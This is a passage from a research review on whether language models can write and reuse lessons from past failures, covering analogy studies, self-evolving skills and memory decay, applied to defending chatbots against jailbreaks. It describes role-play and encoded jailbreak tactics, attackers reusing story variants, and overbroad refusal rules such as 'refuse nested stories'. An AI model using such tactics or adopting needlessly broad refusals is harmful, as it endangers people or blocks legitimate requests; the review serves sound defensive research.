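| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 88.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.3% | 74.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.4% | 91.5% |
| Students | 84.7% | not tested |

Writing the hints helped every model, which is somewhat encouraging for written lessons. But the models could see both possible answers when they wrote the hints, and the published example nearly gives the answer, whereas a jailbreak lesson has to be useful for an attack that its writer hasn't seen. The stories have also been public for decades, so the models may have remembered some of the answers.

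Models and people can get similar overall scores while solving these problems in different ways. Inani and colleagues checked whether the problems that were hard for students were also hard for the models, and found a reliable correlation only for GPT-4o mini without hints (r = 0.53). The test could easily have missed a weaker relationship, because it had just 18 problems and some models scored close to perfect. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that models recognize analogies much as people do.

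### Having the relation and using it

In *The Curious Case of Analogies*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) examined the internals of three open models, of 7 to 14 billion parameters, to find where analogies fail. They gave the models incomplete sentences such as "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to". They kept only analogies for which a model could supply both facts, so that a wrong answer couldn't be due to a missing fact, such as who wrote *1984*.

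They first took analogies that a model had got wrong and replaced the opening pair with a pair from an analogy it had got right about the same relation. This corrected 32 to 38 percent of the errors across models. In these cases, the model had presumably failed to extract the relation from the original pair. They then copied the model's activations at the second name ("Jane Austen") into the position of the word "as", to help the information reach the rest of the sentence. This corrected 26 to 38 percent of the remaining errors. Lee and colleagues conclude that models often extract a relation but fail to apply it, whereas people mostly struggle to extract it.

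The second intervention probably makes this problem look larger than it is. Lee and colleagues tried many combinations of layers and reported the one that corrected the most errors, so their result will include some corrections that happened by chance. The copied activations may also have added missing information about the relation, rather than only moving information the model already had to where it could use it.

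They also studied short stories. Each problem had an original story, an analogous one with little vocabulary in common, and a distractor that shared many of its nouns. To measure how well two stories line up inside the model, they looked for pairs of tokens, one from each story, whose activations were more similar to each other than to those of any other token in the opposite story. For stories of m and n tokens,

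alignment = (number of such pairs) / min(m, n)

When the model chose correctly, the original story aligned better with the analogous story than with the distractor. When it chose wrongly, the original aligned better with the distractor in most layers. A simple classifier could distinguish analogous pairs from pairs with shared nouns about 83 percent of the time using activations from the middle layers, so those activations contained some information about structure. The model can apparently represent the structure and still choose wrongly because of surface similarity. The alignment scores are only correlational, since Lee and colleagues didn't change the alignment to see whether the answers would change.

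All of these models are old or small by the standards of late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The separation between extracting a relation and applying it may persist in newer models. Even if newer models make both kinds of error less often, a good score on recognizing analogies won't show that a model will use a lesson while someone is trying to mislead it.

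The premise that models handle cases much as people do is therefore too simple. Like people, GPT-3 needed a hint on the tumour puzzle, and surface changes made both GPT-4 and people perform worse. But models also have trouble with the order of answers and with applying a relation they have already extracted, which people mostly don't. The argument gives good reason to suspect that lessons will be superficial, but it can't establish that they are.

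### Naming an attack and acting on the name

A model has advantages over a novice when it writes the lesson. Researchers have published descriptions of many attack families, and a model trained on them may recognize a nested story as a known kind of role-play attack. Someone can also instruct the model to describe the attack's method and leave out its topic. It may well write a lesson that a security researcher would accept.

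But someone can describe a problem as an expert would without understanding it as an expert does. In another study, Chi and colleagues gave two experts and two novices three minutes to say everything they could about problems involving an inclined plane. One expert immediately named the laws that might apply and the conditions for using each. One novice described the slope, the block and the friction in detail and mentioned conservation of energy only at the end, without connecting it to any way of solving the problem. When the researchers rewrote these answers as if-then rules, the experts' rules led to solution methods, while the novices' rules led at most to looking for an unknown quantity, such as the mass. *Expertise in Problem Solving* similarly lists not knowing when to use knowledge as a common weakness of novices.

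The same test applies to a jailbreak lesson. "This was a role-play attack that disguised harmful instructions as fiction" describes the attack well but gives no condition or action. An expert might instead write, "If a character explains how to do something dangerous, decide whether to include the explanation as you would if the user had asked for it directly." A model could write the first version by recalling a published description, so it would be hard to tell from the text whether the model could have applied the idea.

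Practice doesn't guarantee understanding. Chi and VanLehn cite a study by Kim and Pak of students who had solved about 1,000 mechanics problems on average. The students' skill at solving problems didn't correlate with their understanding of concepts such as force. A model that has refused thousands of role-play attacks in training may likewise have learned to refuse them without learning why it should.

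Some evidence does suggest that people who can state a principle usually use it. Chi and VanLehn report that in Gick and Holyoak's experiment with two stories, 91 percent of the people who described well what the stories had in common solved the tumour puzzle without a hint, compared with 30 percent of those who described it poorly. But the people who described it well had worked out the principle themselves a few minutes earlier. The model that meets the next jailbreak has only the text of the lesson, which makes it more like Catrambone and Holyoak's students who memorized ideal answers and rarely used them without prompting.

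The model also gets more help when it writes a lesson than when it has to apply one. While writing, it has the full record of the attack and a verdict that the answer was harmful, so it knows there was a trick and only has to explain it. When the next attack arrives, no one tells it that there is a trick. The same model could therefore look like an expert when writing the lesson and like a novice when applying it.

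Expertise isn't always an advantage, either. Wiley's *Expertise as mental set* reports three experiments in which knowledge of a subject could interfere with solving problems that needed an unfamiliar answer. A model that knows the published attack families might make a similar mistake with a new jailbreak. If the attack used a story but worked because part of the request was encoded, the model could classify it as role-play and write a polished lesson about the story instead of the encoding.

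## How well self-written lessons carry over to new tasks

A model can explain a failure well and still write a lesson that doesn't help with the next case, so the lesson has to be tested on cases its writer hasn't seen. Researchers have mostly done this with agents on ordinary tasks, such as editing spreadsheets or fixing bugs, where a program can check the result. These tests are easier than jailbreaks in one respect, because nobody alters the new tasks to get around the lesson. Most of the studies look at skills that a model wrote or revised itself. A skill is a folder of instructions that an agent loads before a task.

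### Training gain, test gain and retention

Piao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?*, compared six methods of producing a skill. In five of them, an agent attempts some training tasks with its current skill, a model rewrites the skill based on the results, and the method keeps the new version if it passes a check. This repeats for up to 20 rounds. In the sixth, the model writes a skill once and never changes it. All six methods used the same model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, and the same agent software. Piao and colleagues froze each final skill before running it on test tasks of the same kind.

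They measured each skill s against the same agent without a skill. If a(s) is the percentage of tasks solved with the skill and a(∅) the percentage solved without one, then

training gain = a(s) − a(∅) on the training tasks

test gain = a(s) − a(∅) on the test tasks

retention = test gain − training gain

A skill keeps its whole gain if retention is zero or more. The comparison with no skill matters because the test tasks may be harder than the training tasks. On a spreadsheet benchmark, for example, the agent solved 42.5 percent of the training tasks and 27.5 percent of the test tasks without a skill. With a skill from a method called EvoSkill, it solved 60 percent of the training tasks and 30 percent of the test tasks. The training gain was 17.5 points and the test gain was 2.5, so retention was −15 points, the worst in the study.

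Six methods on six benchmarks gave 36 results, and in 21 of them the skill improved on the training tasks:

| Benchmark | What was new in the test | Improved in training | Kept the whole gain | Kept part | Kept none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | Other spreadsheets | 6 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Clinical data analysis | Other tasks | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bioinformatics | Other tasks | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
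| Bug fixing | Other software projects | 6 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Clinicians' health questions | Other medical specialties | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Scientific visualization | Other families of data | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **All** | | **21** | **5** | **13** | **3** |

Averaged over the 21, the training gain was 8.4 points and the test gain was 4.5, so a little over half of the improvement carried over. Ten of the 36 test scores were lower than the score with no skill.

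Two of the five complete successes are very small. The visualization skill had gained only 0.4 points in training, and the clinical one solved only one more of the 17 test tasks. The three on health questions are more convincing, because they gained between 4 and 7 points in training and kept all of it in specialties that the training hadn't covered. The spreadsheet skills didn't carry over completely, even though their test tasks were closer to the training tasks. Piao and colleagues think six benchmarks are too few to show whether similarity to the training tasks matters.

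### How much of the gain was luck

Some of the lost improvement was probably due to chance, because selecting skills that improved on 40 training tasks favours those that scored well by luck. *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured how large this effect can be on two newer models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GPT-6-Luna. The paper tested three methods, two of which Piao and colleagues had also used. Each method started from a short, general, human-written skill that requires the agent to check its work before claiming to be finished. It then kept revisions that scored higher on a set of at most 30 practice tasks.

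Zhou and colleagues simulated the same selection with candidates identical to the starting skill. For DeepSeek, this produced gains as large as the reported ones 25 to 94 percent of the time, depending on the run. On test tasks, the sixteen learned skills averaged 0.1 points above the starting skill. Most revisions added rules, half of them about rechecking work, so the learned skills also made the agent read about 16 percent more text.

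The starting skill still beat having no skill in five of the six combinations of model and benchmark, by 2.7 to 9.7 points, and the learned versions mostly kept that advantage but didn't add to it. When two of the methods started from a three-word skill instead, they raised GPT-6-Luna's success on business workflows by 18 and 19 points, to about the level they reached from the skill written by a person, but they gained nothing on customer service tasks.

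A small practice set can also lead a method to discard a good skill. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026) examined skills that *Trace2Skill* (2026), a method for merging lessons from many attempts, had produced and then rejected. With the small model Qwen3.5-9B, most were no better than a few lines written by a person, and one scored 49 percent against 62 percent for the person's version. But one skill, rejected after losing by a single task out of 20, turned out to be better than the person's.

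### From "when required" to "always"

Piao and colleagues also read the skills to see what had gone wrong. In one run, on programming tasks in R, a language for statistics, the skill included a rule to create a summary file when the task required one. In the ninth round, the method changed the rule to require a summary file "for ALL tasks". Success rose by 5 points on the training tasks and fell by 5 points on the test tasks.

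The agent had presumably failed some training tasks by leaving out the summary file. Making the rule unconditional fixed those failures, and too few of the other training tasks penalized an extra file for any harm to show. An earlier revision in the same run had added general checks, such as whether every required file exists and whether tables have the right number of rows and columns. That revision raised the training score by only 2.5 points but the test score by 10. Going by the training scores alone, the summary-file rule looked like the better change. These differences are small (5 points is two tasks out of 40) and come from one run chosen as an illustration.

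Other skills that carried over badly hard-coded column names and an output file, as if every task used the same ones, or contained a long checklist with no indication of when it applied. Piao and colleagues didn't count how common such rules were. A jailbreak memory could overgeneralize in a similar way if "refuse nested stories that contain working instructions for causing harm" became "refuse nested stories".

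Piao and colleagues then tested whether a model could spot these faults by reading the skills. Without seeing any test results, GPT-5.6 Sol rated every finished skill on five questions, including whether the skill describes a reusable procedure and whether it specifies when its rules apply. In 108 of 126 pairs of skills on the same benchmark (86 percent), the higher-rated skill had also done better on the test tasks. In ten of the other 18 pairs, the two skills had tied on the test.

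That figure overstates the judge's accuracy a little. Some of the pairs include the guide from Piao and colleagues' own method, which had the best test score on every benchmark and may have been easy to pick out. If the judge always rated that guide highest, as it did on the spreadsheet benchmark, it was right on 72 of the remaining 90 pairs, or 80 percent.

The judge was much worse at assessing single revisions. For each of 45 revisions, it estimated the chance of fixing a task and the chance of breaking one. On the spreadsheet benchmark, its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.39 with the actual change in test score, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. On the R tasks, the correlation was about zero, and the judge expected both the summary-file rule and the useful general checks to do harm. An operator who reviews jailbreak lessons one at a time as a model writes them would face this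 harder task. Reviewing the whole memory now and then might work better.

### A new skill for every task

Piao and colleagues attribute the problem to using one text for two purposes. Each revision is tailored to the failures at hand but is also used for every later task. Their alternative, Generalizable Skill Optimization (GSO), keeps only a guide on how to write skills. For each new task, a model reads the guide and the task's files, then writes a skill for that task. Column names and file paths go into this temporary skill, which GSO deletes afterwards.

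A person wrote the first version of the guide. It has six parts, which cover reading the task, choosing tools, writing a procedure, checking the result, finding what went wrong and repairing it. After a failed training task, the model looks for the first step that went wrong and rewrites only the part of the guide that should have prevented it. The program then runs the old and new guides on the same validation tasks. If R is the number of tasks that only the new guide gets right and B the number that only the old one gets right, the revision scores

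u = R − 2B

and stays only if u is above zero. A revision that fixes three tasks and breaks one is kept (u = 1), while one that fixes two and breaks one is not (u = 0).

GSO had the highest test score on all six benchmarks:

| Benchmark | No skill | Best of the six other methods | GSO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | 27.5 | 40.0 | 60.0 |
| Clinical data analysis | 58.8 | 64.7 | 76.5 |
| Bioinformatics | 43.5 | 43.5 | 60.9 |
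| Bug fixing | 17.5 | 25.0 | 47.5 |
| Clinicians' health questions | 23.9 | 32.4 | 36.7 |
| Scientific visualization | 58.3 | 61.4 | 70.0 |

These differences are large, but GSO was allowed more steps on each test task. It made an extra model call to write the skill, checked its own output, and could retry once. The other methods did none of this, and checking and retrying can raise a score even without a guide. Piao and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison shows the approach works as a whole but can't show which part is responsible. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the guide came from failures and how much was in it from the start.

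In a version for jailbreaks, the model would write a short note on how to assess each request before answering it. The program wouldn't have to find a matching lesson, which should help with unfamiliar wrappers. However, the note would have to be based on text that the attacker wrote, whereas the files in a spreadsheet task aren't designed to mislead.

### Raw records and general insights

GSO throws away all the detail of past tasks. Most memory systems keep some of it, and Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Transfer Learning*, tested how much is worth keeping when the new task is of a different kind. They used six coding benchmarks, which ranged from programming contests to reproducing results from scientific papers. For each benchmark, the agent could draw only on memories from the others, and a search by embeddings picked three of them per task. GPT-5-mini wrote the memories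 in four formats and then used them:

| Memory | Contents | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.523 |
| Trajectory | The commands the agent ran and their output | 0.534 |
| Workflow | A goal and the actions that achieve it | 0.538 |
| Summary | What the task was and why the attempt succeeded or failed | 0.546 |
| Insight | General advice that doesn't mention specific files | 0.560 |

With insights, the share of tasks that the agent solved in at least one of three attempts rose from 0.542 to 0.568 for DeepSeek V3.2 and from 0.483 to 0.501 for Qwen3-Coder-480B.

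Scores rise steadily as the memories get more abstract, but the formats also differ in other ways, including how the system searches for memories. It found trajectories by comparing the new task with old task descriptions, while for the other formats it had the model write a plan and searched with that. Kim and colleagues therefore ran a second test using only insights. They had a model guess which task each insight came from, taking a good guess as a sign that the insight was still specific to that task. They then compared the most specific 30 percent with the least specific 30 percent. On three of the benchmarks, the agent averaged 0.534 with the general insights and 0.523 with the specific ones (both figures also appear in the table, by coincidence). The general insights did better on each benchmark, by 0.6 to 1.5 points. This is better evidence that abstraction itself helps, though the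 effect is small.

Kim and colleagues had GPT-5 sort the cases in which insights turned a failure into a success. Most of the benefit came from working habits, such as inspecting the code before editing it, making small changes and following the required output format. Only 5.5 percent came from reusing an algorithm. In one case, an insight about writing quick, self-contained tests, taken from a contest problem, helped the agent fix a bug in Django, a framework for building websites.

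That is transfer between very different tasks, but it is more like telling a student to check the answer than like applying the general's strategy to a tumour. Checking the answer is good advice because it depends so little on the particular problem. The equivalent in a jailbreak memory would be a general reminder to watch for harm.

In *SkillEvolBench* (2026), however, agents often made better use of raw records than of the skills distilled from them. The skills could help on tasks close to the original but tended to lose details that mattered for transfer and for combining procedures. Kim and colleagues may have found abstraction more helpful because their records came from other benchmarks, so most of the details were bound to be wrong for the new task. In one of their examples, an agent followed commands recorded on a house-price problem and ran into errors. When the old and new tasks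 are related, the same kind of detail may be what the agent needs.

In the robot experiments in *Explore, Execute, Evolve* (2026), a skill written on one task saved time on another for both agents tested, but it made a first attempt more likely to succeed for only one of them.

### Learning how much to abstract

If the right amount of detail depends on the task, a system might learn it from experience. Liang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning How to Remember*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to write memories for a larger one, either Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-32B. They call the method MCMA. For each recorded attempt, the small model writes several candidate memories that differ in structure and level of detail, and the larger model tries tasks with each. A memory scores 0 if the task fails. Otherwise its score depends on T, the number of steps the agent took:

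score = 0.1 + 0.9 × (T_max − T) / (T_max − T_min)

The quickest success therefore scores 1 and the slowest 0.1. Training then makes the small model more likely to write memories like those that scored well, while the larger model's weights stay fixed.

Liang and colleagues tested this on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in simulated rooms described in text. In rooms not used in training, memories from the trained writer raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from 56 to 81 percent. ExpeL's insights and raw records of earlier attempts each raised it to 72 percent. In another comparison, Qwen3-32B succeeded 84 percent of the time with memories from the same small writer model before it was trained, and 91 percent after. So most of the improvement over having no memory came without training the writer.

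MCMA keeps memories at several levels of abstraction. It gives the agent detailed memories when the new task resembles an old one and abstract memories when it doesn't. MCMA learns how to write the memories, but a hand-designed rule determines which level to use. Liang and colleagues list this as a limitation.

To compare detailed and abstract memories, the researchers took memories from ALFWorld to BabyAI, a game in which an agent follows instructions on a grid. The success rate was 16.7 percent without memories, 13.5 percent with detailed ones and 17.7 percent with abstract ones. If there were 96 tasks, these rates correspond to 16, 13 and 17 successes, so the agent completed only one more task with abstract memories than with none. The results are better evidence that abstract memories avoid harm than that they help.

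Using the trained writer in a new setting worked better than reusing its memories there. A writer trained on simulated science experiments raised Qwen3-8B's success on ALFWorld from 56 to 61 percent, though one trained on ALFWorld reached 72. The ALFWorld writer raised the science score from 19.2 to 27.4, close to the 29.2 reached by the writer trained on those experiments. As with GSO, a way of writing notes may carry over more easily than the notes themselves.

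A jailbreak in a new wrapper wouldn't resemble any stored attack, so MCMA's rule for choosing a level would sensibly give the model the abstract lessons. But most harmless requests don't resemble a stored attack either, and the rule can't distinguish them from the jailbreak.

### Skills written before any attempt

The most discouraging results come from Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, who compared skills written by people with skills that models wrote for themselves. The benchmark has 87 tasks from fields such as finance, engineering and natural science, and programs check the answers. In the self-written condition, an agent first reads the task and writes a skill for it, with instructions not to solve the task. A fresh session of the same agent then attempts the task with only that skill. The figures are the percentages of attempts that succeeded:

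| Agent | No skill | Self-written skill | Human-written skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

The self-written skills lowered success by 8.1 to 11.5 points, while the human-written ones raised it by 18.2 to 24.8. The gain from the human-written skills is partly due to how Li and colleagues built the benchmark, since they took skills from the top quarter for quality and rejected tasks on which the skills made no measurable difference. That selection can't explain why the self-written skills lowered success.

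Li and colleagues examined a sample of the runs to explain the results. In 10 of 12 runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never opened the skill its earlier session had written, so the skill's content could not have affected the result. In Claude Code, where both sessions shared one run, writing the skill sometimes left no time for the task. On one task, the agent produced a correct file while preparing the skill but saved it in the wrong place because it had been told not to solve the task.

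Some skills were also wrong. For a task about the mass of a scanned object, the model wrote as a "critical gotcha" that the measurements were in millimetres and included a script to convert them. The second session used the script and submitted a mass that was off by a factor of a thousand. The human-written skill has the opposite advice, not to assume millimetres. The benchmark's maintainers later changed the checker to accept answers based on millimetres as well, which weakens this example. On another task the self-written skill worked very well, but only because it listed the exact faults to fix in that one program.

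Bek, Bok and Sun (2026), in *Knowledge or Calculator?*, repeated the comparison on investment management tasks. They tested nine models but left Phi-4 out of the main analysis because it ran out of turns on every task. The others were GPT-5.4, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Grok 4, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-5.1. On a scale from 0 to 100, their average score was 36.6 without a skill, 52.8 with human-written skills and 37.1 with self-written ones. The half-point gain from self-written skills could easily be chance, and using those skills roughly doubled the amount of text the models processed.

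The models loaded their own skills in 98 percent of cases, so a failure to read them can't explain this result. Bek and colleagues also tested the documents and programs in the human-written skills separately. The programs alone added 19.5 points and the documents alone added 5.6. Much of the advantage of human-written skills therefore comes from working code, which a jailbreak lesson doesn't usually have. The 5.6-point gain from documents is a fairer benchmark for a written lesson, though part of it came from one document that listed the exact labels the checker expected.

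In a smaller follow-up with four models, Bek and colleagues stopped cutting long documents short. Models then scored 3.9 points higher with self-written documents than with no skill, and another 6.6 points higher with comparable human-written ones. So skills that models write for themselves can help, and some of the earlier failure came from the set-up.

### What a failure adds

A skill written before any attempt can contain only what the model already knew or could read in the task. If the model would make a mistake while solving the task, it may well make the same mistake in the skill and present it to the next session as fact. A lesson written after a failure can also draw on the record of the attempt and the verdict, so the SkillsBench results are not direct evidence about lessons from jailbreaks. Bek and colleagues also note that they didn't test skills that a model corrects over many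 tasks.

*SkillGen* (2026) argues that lessons drawn only from failures can be misleading, while successes alone don't show what the agent is missing. Its method uses both. A jailbreak memory similarly needs harmless requests as well as attacks.

In Piao and colleagues' study, skills revised after practice with feedback did no better on average than a skill the model wrote once and never revised. Averaged over the six benchmarks, the unrevised skill raised test scores by 2.2 points, while the five methods that revised their skills averaged a gain of 1.5. The best of the five gained 3.3 points, and the worst scored 2.9 points below having no skill. The test sets are too small to rank the methods, but there is no sign that learning from failures gave a large advantage, even though a reliable program had marked every attempt.

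The content of the instructions may help explain the mixed results. Many of those that failed assert a detail of the task, such as that a summary file is needed, that a column has a certain name, or that the units are millimetres. Many of those that helped tell the agent how to find such details, by checking which files the task requires, reading how its output will be scored, or looking up the units before converting them. Researchers picked out these examples, so the pattern is suggestive at best. The benefit of instructions to check also seems to have a limit, since Zhou and colleagues' learned skills added many more rules about checking to a skill that already required it, and success didn't improve.

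Jailbreak lessons differ in the same way. "Nested stories are attacks" is a claim about the next request, while taking the characters out of a story to see what instructions remain is a way to check that request. However, an agent can settle the question of the summary file by rereading the task, but it has no equally simple check for harm.

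## Lessons that are too narrow, too broad or false

The summary-file rule that Piao and colleagues found was good advice for tasks that required a summary file and bad advice for other tasks. The problem was its scope, meaning the conditions under which a lesson applies. If a lesson doesn't state its scope, the model has to guess it.

A lesson is too narrow if its wording leaves out cases where following it would help, and too broad if it covers cases where following it wouldn't. It is false if it misidentifies what went wrong, so that following it wouldn't have fixed even the original case. Suppose the jailbreak was a nested story about breaking into a network. "Refuse nested stories about breaking into networks" would be too narrow, because it doesn't cover the same story about poison. "Refuse nested stories" would be too broad, because it also covers a nested story that contains a grandmother's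 bread recipe. "Decode encoded requests before judging them" would be false, because nothing in the story was encoded.

A lesson can be both too narrow and too broad. "Refuse nested stories" blocks some harmless requests and also misses the hypothetical scenario about poison. Adding conditions would make it miss more attacks, and removing conditions would make it block more harmless requests, so it needs a different condition.

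### A memory that got worse with practice

A model can draw wrong lessons from correct experience. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* with a set of puzzles called ARC-AGI Stream. In each puzzle, the model sees ten pairs of coloured grids and writes a Python program that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Every puzzle combines one of six rules for picking out shapes (for example, the largest ones or those inside a frame) with one of seven changes to those shapes, such as recolouring or shifting. Puzzles with the same picking rule form a family.

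The researchers took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without any memory. GPT-5.4 then received correct solutions to them one at a time and updated its lessons after each. After ten rounds, its accuracy on the same puzzles had fallen from 100 to about 54 percent. (The paper's results show that 54 percent is the accuracy, though its abstract calls it the failure rate.) When GPT-5.4 wrote its lessons from all 19 solutions at once, it still solved at least 18 of the puzzles.

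In one such run, the memory ended up with a single lesson, which was to treat the largest shape as a frame, erase it and everything outside it, and hollow out whatever is inside. Zhang and colleagues then gave GPT-5.4 a new puzzle whose correct rule was to erase every shape of one colour. GPT-5.4 wrote a short program that worked on all ten test grids when it didn't have the lesson. When it did, it treated the colour to be erased as the colour of the frame, and its program failed on all ten.

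The fall from 100 percent exaggerates the damage, because the researchers chose puzzles the model had already solved, and a model that solves a puzzle once may fail it the next time, with or without lessons. In a larger test, they took 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory, and it solved an average of 58.5 percent of them per run without memory. It solved 55.1 percent with lessons from one round of updates and 38.5 percent with lessons from ten rounds. The 20-point drop from no memory to ten rounds is a better estimate of the harm. Ten repeats of the original experiment also made writing the lessons all at once look less safe. The model solved 70 percent of the 19 puzzles with those lessons, compared with 56 percent with lessons written one puzzle at a time.

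Early gains were also followed by decline in other settings. In a simulated science laboratory, scores peaked after about 20 updates and then fell until the experiment stopped at 100. In a simulated online shop, an agent scored 0.64 with a memory built from 8 examples, but 0.20 with one built from 128, no better than with no memory.

### Misgrouped cases and lost conditions

Zhang and colleagues identify three causes, one of which is that the model combines cases that don't belong together. When they forced GPT-5.4 to turn every new batch of puzzles into lessons, it often merged puzzles from different families. One lesson began with correct instructions for frame puzzles but continued with instructions to find a matching shape outside the frame and use its colour to mark the centre of the shape inside, which is not how any of the puzzle families work. GPT-5.4 could still tell the families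 apart. When it was free to store solutions unchanged, it built a collection that covered all six, but this took 568 puzzles. Lessons for household tasks in simulated rooms were better when the researchers sorted the tasks by type beforehand, but a chatbot under attack receives jailbreaks unsorted.

Another cause is that rewriting removes the conditions under which a lesson applies. In simulated houses, lessons about picking up an object and putting it somewhere increasingly interfered with tasks in which the agent had to clean the object first. In the science laboratory, one agent wrote separate lessons for each of 15 tasks, while another merged lessons from every new task into one shared memory. Based on a language model's grading of the entries, overgeneralized lessons accumulated about five times as fast in the shared memory as in the separate lessons.

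A lesson may depend on a condition that is easy to overlook. In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that had learned to request pages of search results until one contained fewer items than the page limit. This works only if the agent knows the limit. The agent assumed it was 20, but the app returned 5 items at a time, so the agent mistook the first page for the last and missed the rest. Several attempts had independently produced this lesson, but this repetition was not evidence that it was correct. The researchers rewrote the lesson by hand so that the agent sets the limit itself and continues until a page comes back empty.

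### Overfitting to a narrow stream

The third cause matters most for jailbreaks. Zhang and colleagues repeatedly gave the model puzzles from a single family. Its performance stayed stable on exact repeats but collapsed on simple variations. The lessons had come to describe the puzzles the model had seen instead of the method for solving them. This is a failure of near transfer, because the variations still used the same picking rule, whereas a jailbreak in an unfamiliar wrapper may share only a tactic with earlier ones.

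More examples don't help if they are all alike. In the earlier illustration, a model lists ten features of an attack. If all the attacks in the stream share eight of those features, 2⁸ − 1 = 255 explanations remain possible, whether the model has seen two attacks or two thousand.

Repetition can also make a lesson too vague. In another experiment, GPT-5-mini rewrote its memory 50 times while seeing only one puzzle, which was to recolour the largest object. Its first lesson mentioned "max size" as an example of what to measure. By the fiftieth rewrite, the lesson was to find the maximum of "a derived per-object numeric attribute", with no mention of size. A program that follows this lesson would have to work out from the examples what to measure, which is most of the puzzle. Identical cases provide no evidence about which words in a lesson are essential, so the model may keep incidental ones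 or drop important ones.

Attackers largely determine which jailbreaks a defence learns from. Someone who finds a story that gets a harmful request past the model has good reason to reuse it with minor changes, and software can send hundreds of versions. A defence that learns from these attacks might block every stored one when a tester replays them, but still miss a new version with a small change to the story. A perfect score on replayed attacks is therefore weak evidence that the lessons generalize.

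### What the updates destroy

To find out which part of updating does the damage, Zhang and colleagues changed what GPT-5.4 could do to its memory while keeping the puzzles and their order the same. It updated the memory after every puzzle, and the researchers tested it on 50 new puzzles from the same families after 400 updates:

| What GPT-5.4 did with its memory | Accuracy on new puzzles |
|---|---|
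| Had no memory | 38.6% |
| Rewrote existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Only added lessons, with earlier ones in view | 50.0% |
| Added and deleted lessons, with earlier ones in view | 64.0% |
| Only added lessons, with earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Kept the correct solutions and wrote no lessons | 76.6% |

The table doesn't clearly support the researchers' claim that rewriting is the most damaging single step. Stopping the rewriting gained 7 points, while hiding the earlier lessons gained another 20. An early mistake probably influences every lesson the model writes while it can see that mistake. Hiding the earlier lessons didn't help when GPT-5.4 updated its memory only once per eight puzzles, so the problem seems to come from frequent updates. Hiding them is also impractical, because a model that can't see its old lessons keeps writing them again. Small differences in the table mean little,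 since one puzzle is worth 2 points and repeated runs of the rewriting version typically varied by about 7.

Even with the best lessons, accuracy was 6.6 points lower than with the stored solutions. Those solutions were working Python code. When Zhang and colleagues stored solutions in ordinary language instead, accuracy was 70.4 percent, about the same as with the best lessons. They attribute the gap to information lost when the model first writes a lesson, but that information may have been the code itself. If so, the gap has little bearing on jailbreak lessons.

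The amount of text in the prompt doesn't explain the decline either. Padding the prompt with up to 790,000 tokens of other puzzles lowered accuracy by less than 4 points. An automated search for better instructions raised the accuracy of a model with a damaged memory from 48 to 66 percent, mainly by adding an instruction to treat stored strategies as tentative hints and ignore them if they conflicted with the model's own reasoning. The same instruction could weaken a jailbreak defence, because an attacker wants the model to find reasons to ignore the lesson. Hu and Hooi found that more attacks succeeded when their rules were only reminders.

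Newer models had the same trouble. The researchers put four of them in charge of their own memories, using a coding agent that could inspect, revise and delete anything in the store:

| Model | No memory | Best score along the way | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

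Part of the drop from the best score is probably luck, so it is fairer to compare the final score with the score without memory. Two models each finished 10 points lower, one finished with the same score and Claude Sonnet 5 finished 8 points higher. On average, the four models scored 3 points lower after 400 steps of experience.

### When to keep records and when to keep lessons

Kim and colleagues found that general insights transferred better than raw records, which seems to contradict these results. One difference is that they took their records from other benchmarks, whereas the test puzzles in ARC-AGI Stream come from the same families as the stored solutions, so an old program may need only small changes.

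The results on household tasks fit this explanation. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 mini records of earlier attempts at the same types of task, each summarized separately, and its success rate rose from 52 to 91 percent. The best of three published methods for turning those attempts into lessons raised it to 75 percent. But on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded 74 percent of the time with one method's lessons and at most 70 percent with records.

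Another difference is that Kim and colleagues did not put their insights through hundreds of rounds of revision. Jayaram and colleagues also processed their lessons only once. Their agent wrote one to three short lessons after each practice task on AppWorld, and a model then merged equivalent ones. For DeepSeek-V3.2, this reduced 290 lessons to 191, which raised its success on new tasks from 79.8 to 89.3 percent. When the researchers asked for a small set of highly relevant rules instead, they got 12 that read well but raised success by only 2.9 points. Most of the 191 lessons had come up only once, and a summarizer tends to discard such lessons as unimportant.

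Lessons can help even when new tasks resemble old ones, as long as the model doesn't keep rewriting the lessons or compress them too much. Records are most useful when a new task closely matches an old one, and lessons are most useful when the old details would mislead. A chatbot faces both situations because attackers reuse old wrappers and invent new ones.

Keeping the record of each attack also makes it possible to correct a bad lesson later. But the record of a successful attack contains text that has already jailbroken the model, and putting that text back into the model's input might jailbreak it again. It may be safer to store the full records separately and use them only to write and test lessons.

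### Testing a lesson before storing it

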